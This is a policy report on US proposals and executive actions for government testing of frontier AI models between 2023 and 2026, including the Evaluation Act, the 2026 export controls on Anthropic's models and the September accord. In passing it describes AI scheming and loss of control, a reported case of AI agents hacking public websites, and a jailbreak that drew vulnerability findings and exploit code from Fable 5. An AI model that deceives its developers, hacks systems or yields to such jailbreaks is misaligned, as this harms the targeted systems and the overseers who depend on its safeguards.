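In September 2023, as eight more companies joined the White House's voluntary commitments, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. The framework was an outline with no legal force. Its goals included a licensing system run by an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

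The senators' proposal would have required companies to get a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, according to the wording quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023) reported that applicants would have had to test their own models before deployment. The oversight body could then have audited the companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*.

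A licensing office can stop a model without proving that it is dangerous, because the company needs permission first. This made the framework stricter in principle than any of the bills that followed. It also covered models that those bills would have missed, because they used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a California committee estimated in June 2024 that training the most advanced models had taken about a tenth of that.

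The framework did not set the standard a model had to meet to earn a licence. CSET commented that the government would have to define some key elements before it could license AI developers appropriately. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but the testing bill he and Hawley introduced two years later did not require a licence.

### The Romney framework and bill of 2024

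Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led a group focused on the most extreme AI risks. The group published a framework in April 2024 and based a bill on it, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Romney introduced the bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), on 19 December 2024 with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent.

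The Romney bill dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in those fields. A covered model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States". This condition is hard to reconcile with a duty to test models before release, because an unreleased model has no users. A court would probably have read the condition to include models that a developer was about to offer to US users.

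A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have run the process, under an Under Secretary confirmed by the Senate:

1. **Design.** Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would design an evaluation with help from agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. It would measure how far a model increased risk above a baseline, meaning what a person could do without access to such a model.
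2. **Testing.** The developer would run the evaluation on its own model before release and send the results to the office with a written notice. FedScoop (2024) called this a "take-home test".
3. **Review.** The Under Secretary could then open a review, which had to end within 90 days of accepting the notice. Officials would grade the results with standard rubrics and could demand any additional materials they considered necessary.
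4. **Decision.** The Under Secretary could prohibit the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. The developer would receive an explanation.
5. **Appeal.** The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each had a 90-day limit.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Other breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

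The bill did not provide for compelled testing in the strict sense, because the developer's staff would have run the evaluation. But officials would have written the questions, so a developer could not have chosen an easy test, as it can under California's SB 53. A developer could still have tested half-heartedly, for instance by making little effort to bypass the model's safeguards. Officials might have caught this by using their power to demand more materials, though the bill did not say whether they could demand an account on the model or a copy of its weights.

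The bill also did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to finish. It prohibited a model's release only after the Under Secretary had decided against it. The Secretary of Commerce could have required developers to wait by regulation, since the bill allowed rules on timing.

Other sections would have required developers to follow federal standards for red-team testing during training and for protecting model weights. Owners of data centres above the capacity threshold in Executive Order 14110 would have had to report those facilities. As a statutory duty, this would have survived President Trump's revocation of the order a month later.

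### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill was still pending in early December 2026. It would move evaluation from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Energy, which would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

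The Evaluation Act would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill has no revenue or cost test, so a university or a small company above the threshold would have the same duties as the largest developers. Those duties would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, including anyone who takes steps to start training one. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

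#### What developers would owe

Each developer would have to "participate in the program" and give the Secretary, on request, the materials and information necessary to carry it out. These "may include":

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its model weights or other adjustable parameters
- its "interface engine or other implementation"
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

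Under the Evaluation Act, developers would have to provide their weights only if the Secretary requested them and the request was necessary for the program. The bill does not specify who decides what is necessary, so a developer might argue in court that testers could do their work without a copy. The bill still goes further than Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and the two state laws, none of which gave officials a right to demand the weights.

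The bill would ban anyone from "deploying" a covered system without complying with these duties. Deploying means providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, whether by selling it or publishing it as open source. The fine for violating the duties or the ban would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. SB 53, by comparison, caps fines at $1 million per violation.

#### What the testers would do

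The program would have to offer "standardized and classified testing and evaluation" to measure how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The tests would have to match or exceed real-world methods of getting around a model's safeguards, and the red-team testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind model evaluations", a term the bill does not define. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified.

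Testers would look for a much wider range of problems than under the Romney bill. Adverse incidents would include threats to critical infrastructure, foreign adversaries or terrorists using a system as a weapon, and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators. Loss of control would also count, and this bill defines it broadly enough to cover any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", including a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

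The definition also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A laboratory test probably could not measure these effects, because they depend largely on how employers and others use a model after its release.

#### The plan for permanent rules

Testing under the Evaluation Act is meant to prepare for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, based on the test results. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding needed. The Secretary would update it every year.

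The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance in most areas. The options could include nationalization. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have at most about nine months for testing before the first plan was due. That might be enough to test several models, but it would leave little time to find out whether the tests predicted real harm.

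### What would stop a release

Under the Romney bill, a bad evaluation result could have led to a ban on release. The Evaluation Act would ban a release only if the developer had not taken part or had not handed over what the Secretary requested, regardless of the evaluation result.

| Situation | Romney bill | Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses to take part | Fine of up to $1 million a day; the Attorney General could seek a court order | Release is unlawful; fine of at least $1 million a day |
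| Tests show that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon | The Under Secretary could prohibit release | Release is lawful if the developer has complied |
| Tests show that the model deceives its developer, with no link to weapons or cyberattacks | No power to prohibit release | Release is lawful if the developer has complied |
| The developer wants to release the model before officials have finished | No express ban until the Under Secretary prohibits release | Unclear |
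| The developer only uses the model internally | No pre-release evaluation | Duty to take part, but no ban on use |

Suppose Energy Department testers found that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. They would describe the danger in their report and could recommend safeguards, but the developer could release the model without adding any. The government would know about the danger before release, which it might not under SB 53, but it would need some other legal power to act.

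The bill's text has no approval step, but some press coverage suggested a stronger bill. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval".

The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define participation or set a deadline for completing a test. Officials could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, or keep asking for more materials. A developer that released its model anyway would risk the daily fine. The bill also has no appeal process like the one in the Romney bill, so the developer would have to go to court under general law.

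### The arguments over mandatory evaluation

Hawley and Blumenthal presented their bill mainly as a way to inform Congress and the public. In a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. The bill's stated purpose is to base regulation on test data, which partly answers Newsom's objection, in his veto message, that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

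In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, the two senators cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Such incidents strengthen the senators' case because they suggest that developers can misjudge their own systems. They are weaker evidence that federal testers would have found the problem, which would depend on the tests and on how closely the test conditions matched the real ones.

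A post on the website of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, also supported the bill, though the views were the author's own. The post, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), argued that despite a "handful of small issues", the bill would give the government the awareness it needed to keep up with a fast-changing technology.

One objection to the Evaluation Act is that its information-gathering program would turn into regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the Act does not authorise the Energy Department to regulate AI systems, but argued that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into an active one. Supporters can reply that the program would expire after seven years and that any licensing system would need a new act of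 Congress. This is only partly convincing, because the ban on deployment would apply from the start and the Secretary would have to recommend permanent rules.

#### Delay

Critics of New York's RAISE Act had already objected to rigid duties before deployment, and their objection applies to both federal bills. Under the Romney bill, a review, a second review and an appeal could have taken about nine months if done one after another, long enough for a competitor to release a better model. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued more generally in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules, Solender reported.

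The Romney bill's sponsors tried to limit the delay by setting fixed deadlines, and many models would have needed only the first review or none. The Evaluation Act is more vulnerable to criticism over delay because it has no deadline. Its sponsors could add one without weakening the tests much. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the same department 30 days to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model.

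An underfunded evaluation program would probably take longer, test less thoroughly, or both. The Romney bill authorised $50 million for its new office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. As Chemical Facility Security News pointed out, the Evaluation Act provides no new funding, although its testers would need to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

#### The secrecy of weights

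A government copy of a model's weights would give thieves another target. The Evaluation Act mentions classified testing but contains no rules on how officials must store weights, who may use them or when to delete them. The Romney bill at least required procedures to protect proprietary and sensitive information.

Supporters can point out that the Energy Department already guards nuclear weapons secrets. The department also might not need a copy of the model's weights, because its testers could work on the developer's machines. The bill allows this but does not require it. An amendment could make on-site testing the normal method and let officials take the weights only when on-site testing would not work. This would remove much of the security risk and keep the tests.

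#### The missing passing mark

Experts disagree on how much help with a weapon, or how much deception, should keep a model off the market. The Evaluation Act avoids this problem by collecting evidence first and leaving the standard to a later Congress. This order is reasonable if dangerous models are some years away. If they arrive during the first year of testing, the government would have test results but no power under the bill to act on them.

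The Romney bill, by contrast, left the decision to a single Under Secretary, who could have used the bill's baseline to measure how much a model increased the danger but would still have had to decide how much was too much. An Under Secretary might have prohibited models with little cause for fear of being blamed for an attack, or prohibited none for fear of being blamed for losing ground to China. The rubrics and appeals would have limited this discretion somewhat, because the developer would have known how officials would grade its results and the Under Secretary would have had to explain a ban.

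### What happened to the bills

The Senate referred the Romney bill to its Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill lapsed with all other unfinished bills when that Congress ended two weeks later, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists it as defunct. The bill's supporters had expected to continue their effort in the next Congress. In ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad". But Romney left the Senate in January 2025.

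The Evaluation Act went to the same committee, and that referral is still the latest action in LegisLetter's bill-tracking entry, *S. 2938*. In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied the program almost word for word into a much larger draft, the U.S. Senate's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos* Across American Industry Act. The draft, which has blanks for the bill number and committee, keeps the 10^26 threshold, the list of materials, the ban on deployment, the minimum fine and the seven-year limit.

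Blackburn's draft also includes the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law and keep its testing voluntary. A developer could decline to work with CAISI at the Commerce Department but would have to submit to testing by the Energy Department. This could work if CAISI and the Energy Department shared staff and methods, but otherwise the government might test the same model twice.

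Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that her sources thought only a different measure, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027.

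In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also announced a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Such liability gives companies a reason to test their own products but does not give officials the authority to test them.

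The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. On 1 December it was still unclear what they would do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Evaluation Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but it would then compete with newer proposals such as the American AI Security Act.

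## The executive branch in 2026: voluntary review, export controls and an accord

While the Evaluation Act was in committee, the Trump administration set up its own review of frontier models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 made the review voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took them offline for every customer.

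### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day limit

Much of Washington's concern that spring was about Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had warned about the model's hacking capabilities and held it back from wide release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. By early May, when CAISI announced new testing agreements, officials were reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release.

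The draft order that circulated later in May would have asked developers to voluntarily share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release and to give early access to certain operators of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 May. The Pentagon could have used the time to study the models, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. ITPro expected Trump to sign as early as 21 May, but the signing did not go ahead. The order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

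The order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model, so a developer can offer a week and still meet its terms. The draft had called for at least 90 days.

The two periods also end at different points. Under the order, the 30 days end at the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, though many press accounts say they end at public release. If a developer gives a model to those partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public does. The cut from the draft is therefore smaller than it looks for a developer that releases in stages, though it is larger for one that offers the government only a few days.

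### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order's text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The section does not mention CAISI by name. It has four main parts:

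1. **Classified tests.** The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They may share assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate.
2. **Designation.** The agencies set a threshold of cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model that is still under development.
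3. **Access.** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. **Trusted partners.** Developers can work with the government to choose who gets early access, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Unlike most earlier US texts, the order defines a covered frontier model by what it can do rather than by a compute threshold. Developers cannot work out for themselves whether a model qualifies, because the capability threshold is classified. The definition also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws.

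The order does not define "access". It could mean an account on the model, a version without safeguards, or a copy of the weights. Whatever form it takes, the government must accept appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The Evaluation Act has no comparable rules. But the order's nondisclosure terms could also keep the public from learning what the testers found.

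Section 3 sets no consequences for a model that does badly. It is partly meant to give banks and utilities early access to a powerful model so they can find and repair their own flaws before attackers find them. Another section directs officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get covered models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities.

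The most explicit limit is section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement anyway, so he gave up little legal power by including the clause. It settled the argument inside the administration, at least formally.

The clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers that Congress has granted to agencies. The Commerce Department could therefore require an export licence for a model without contradicting the order.

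### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for coverage were classified.

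White House staff took companies through the framework the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) also lists Google among the companies at the meeting and reports that they agreed to the arrangement. Meta's attendance was notable because the White House had publicly pressed it in June to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The administration has not published a list of participants.

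What the public knows of the terms comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings:

- *Coverage.* A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.
- *Open models.* The framework excludes models whose weights the developer publishes, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
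- *Timing.* Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early versions.
- *Reviewers.* Officials from several parts of the administration will run the review.
- *Security.* Submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of access.

Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what customers will get, including its safeguards, but it leaves the developer less time to correct a serious fault. Officials also learn nothing about the months when the company may already have been using the model internally. Axios also reported that the framework would limit employees' access during the review, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a company that submitted a model would have to restrict its internal use for up to 30 days, a much heavier burden than letting officials send it test questions.

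The framework excludes open models, including some of those that worry Washington most. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open models that come close to the best American ones. A voluntary framework could hardly reach these companies anyway. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. Some American developers of open models complained to Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

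Critics with opposing views on regulation generally disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies could read would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills to replace the arrangement, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

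There is good reason to classify the cyber benchmark, because developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks American officials fear. It is harder to justify withholding the review procedure, such as how long a review lasts, what testers may use and how companies can dispute a finding. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

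### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Before the framework existed, the government had already intervened in the release of models from two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes a licence requirement; Anthropic disables both | |
| 25 June | | News breaks that the White House has asked for a limited release |
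| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Limited preview begins |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws all the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use | |
| 9 July | | General release |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale.

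Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

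#### The stated reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters story in Dawn. Anthropic gave a different account of what prompted the letter in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but that they had described the problem only verbally and the letter contained no specific details.

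Researchers at Amazon had found the method. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company had a large commercial interest in this conclusion. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the administration to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, taking Fable 5 offline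 did little to keep these abilities from attackers, who could have used other models.

#### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such letters usually concern specific customers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

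*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its section 4817(b)(1) power before.

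Mayer Brown raised several doubts about whether these provisions stretched far enough:

- *The model as technology.* Earlier US controls on AI had applied to model weights. The 2018 act covers information necessary for developing, producing or using some other controlled item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item.
- *Remote access.* A customer sends requests to a model on the developer's computers and never receives the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would add this power, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.
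- *Geography.* The military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding a diversion risk, but had doubts about the law and the scope of the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. A congressional letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also questioned this new use of export law.

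Lutnick's letter also went much further than the Institute for Law & AI's suggested licence for sending weights overseas, because it covered ordinary use of a model that stayed on the developer's own machines. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

#### How the restriction ended

Company staff and officials negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the remaining diversion risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

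Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

CAISI's part in the decision is unclear. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they said this of the old safeguards, their opinion is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model. But Anthropic, which benefits from this account, is its only source, and the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing assessments that same month. Lutnick credited the Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of his department.

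Jeffrey Kessler, who heads that bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so his answer does not show whether anyone consulted CAISI's testers before the letter went out.

Anthropic also promised that, for models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and supply computing power for government tests. Lutnick mentioned a similar commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" in his letter of 26 June. No statute backed these promises, but Anthropic made them during a dispute in which the government controlled whether it could sell its best model.

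### The delay of GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The request did not involve an export-control letter. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source said the government was responding to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

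OpenAI agreed, and *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company told the government who its preview partners were. OpenAI objected to the process becoming a long-term default because, it said, the process kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It accepted the delay because it considered this the surest route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI judged that the model had not crossed its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

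CAISI had a clearer role here. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that CAISI carried out additional tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Its source said the administration had then given a "green light" for general release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that the tests and meetings were voluntary and that the company alone decided when to release.

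Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI needed no permit and could lawfully have released the model to everyone on 26 June, but the release would have come two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a competitor. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic dispute. Fear of export controls therefore cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, but it may help explain why the company accepted a restriction it publicly disliked.

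### Did export controls stand in for a testing power?

One explanation of these events is that the government had no power to test models, so it used the blunter power of export controls. Some of the evidence supports this. No statute let officials order a review of Fable 5 or require a repair within a set time. The export letter was aimed at foreigners, but American hospitals and software companies lost the model too. Just Security argued that the Commerce Department might be limited to one-off, private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

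But officials seem to have had access to the model. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers in the weeks before launch, and that they and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the government has not published its own. If they are accurate, officials already had the access that a law requiring Anthropic to submit Fable 5 for testing would have given them.

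The jailbreak also came to light after release, through researchers at another company. A compulsory test can miss such a method, and the government needed no special power to examine it afterwards because anyone could use Fable 5. Officials lacked a proportionate way to act on the finding. A statute could have let them order a fix by a deadline, restrict only the risky functions, or hear the developer's evidence before a suspension. The explanation therefore holds much better for a power over releases than for a power to test.

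Another possible explanation is political. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security noted speculation that the administration was singling it out. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken this theory somewhat, because they suggest that officials were worried about any model with similar hacking abilities. They do not disprove it, because OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received a legal order. However, the two cases are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's model was still unreleased and a request could be enough at that stage.

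After the episode, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. A compulsory process with published rules would restrict companies more often than the June letter did, but they would know in advance what an official could demand and how to appeal.

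### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

In September the administration turned to outside auditors. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House called an accord on "Super Intelligence". The commitments are formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had accepted the 2023 voluntary commitments, are not among the six.

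The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, particularly on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
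3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and oversees repairs.

The audit term is firmer than the 2023 promise of outside testing. An auditor examining a company's monitoring might find that nobody reads the alerts sent when a model tries to reach a system it should not. The 2023 commitments covered tests of models, which would not necessarily have revealed this.

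However, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will help set the standards for their own audits. Auditors report to the board committee, and Business Standard's account mentions no duty to publish their findings or send them to a federal agency, so officials may never see them. On the six levels of access, this is a third-party audit.

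An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. It did not turn the companies' commitments into law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding". If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed and the board committee did nothing, the company would have broken its commitment, but the accord would give the government no way to make it act.

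## From disclosure to required private audits, 2026

Under the September accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Legislators had been trying since the spring to require such audits by law and to give officials the results. Illinois passed a law that requires audits, and a New York bill would add them to the RAISE Act. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat proposed having government-licensed private bodies judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough.

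### Audits in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. It passed shortly before a federal draft on the same subject appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York legislators had dropped an audit requirement from their own bills in 2025, and Newsom had vetoed one in 2024 as part of SB 1047.

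Two California bills dealt with auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private verification organisations. A registry helps officials track who is working as an auditor, but it does not require developers to hire one.

New York's pending bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), dates from 29 July. It would apply to the developers that already have the heavier duties under the RAISE Act, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to hire a "third party verifier" every year to report on:

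- whether the developer has complied with its safety framework
- where the framework needs more detail before anyone can judge compliance
- whether the developer's redactions are lawful
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk contradict the verifier's findings.

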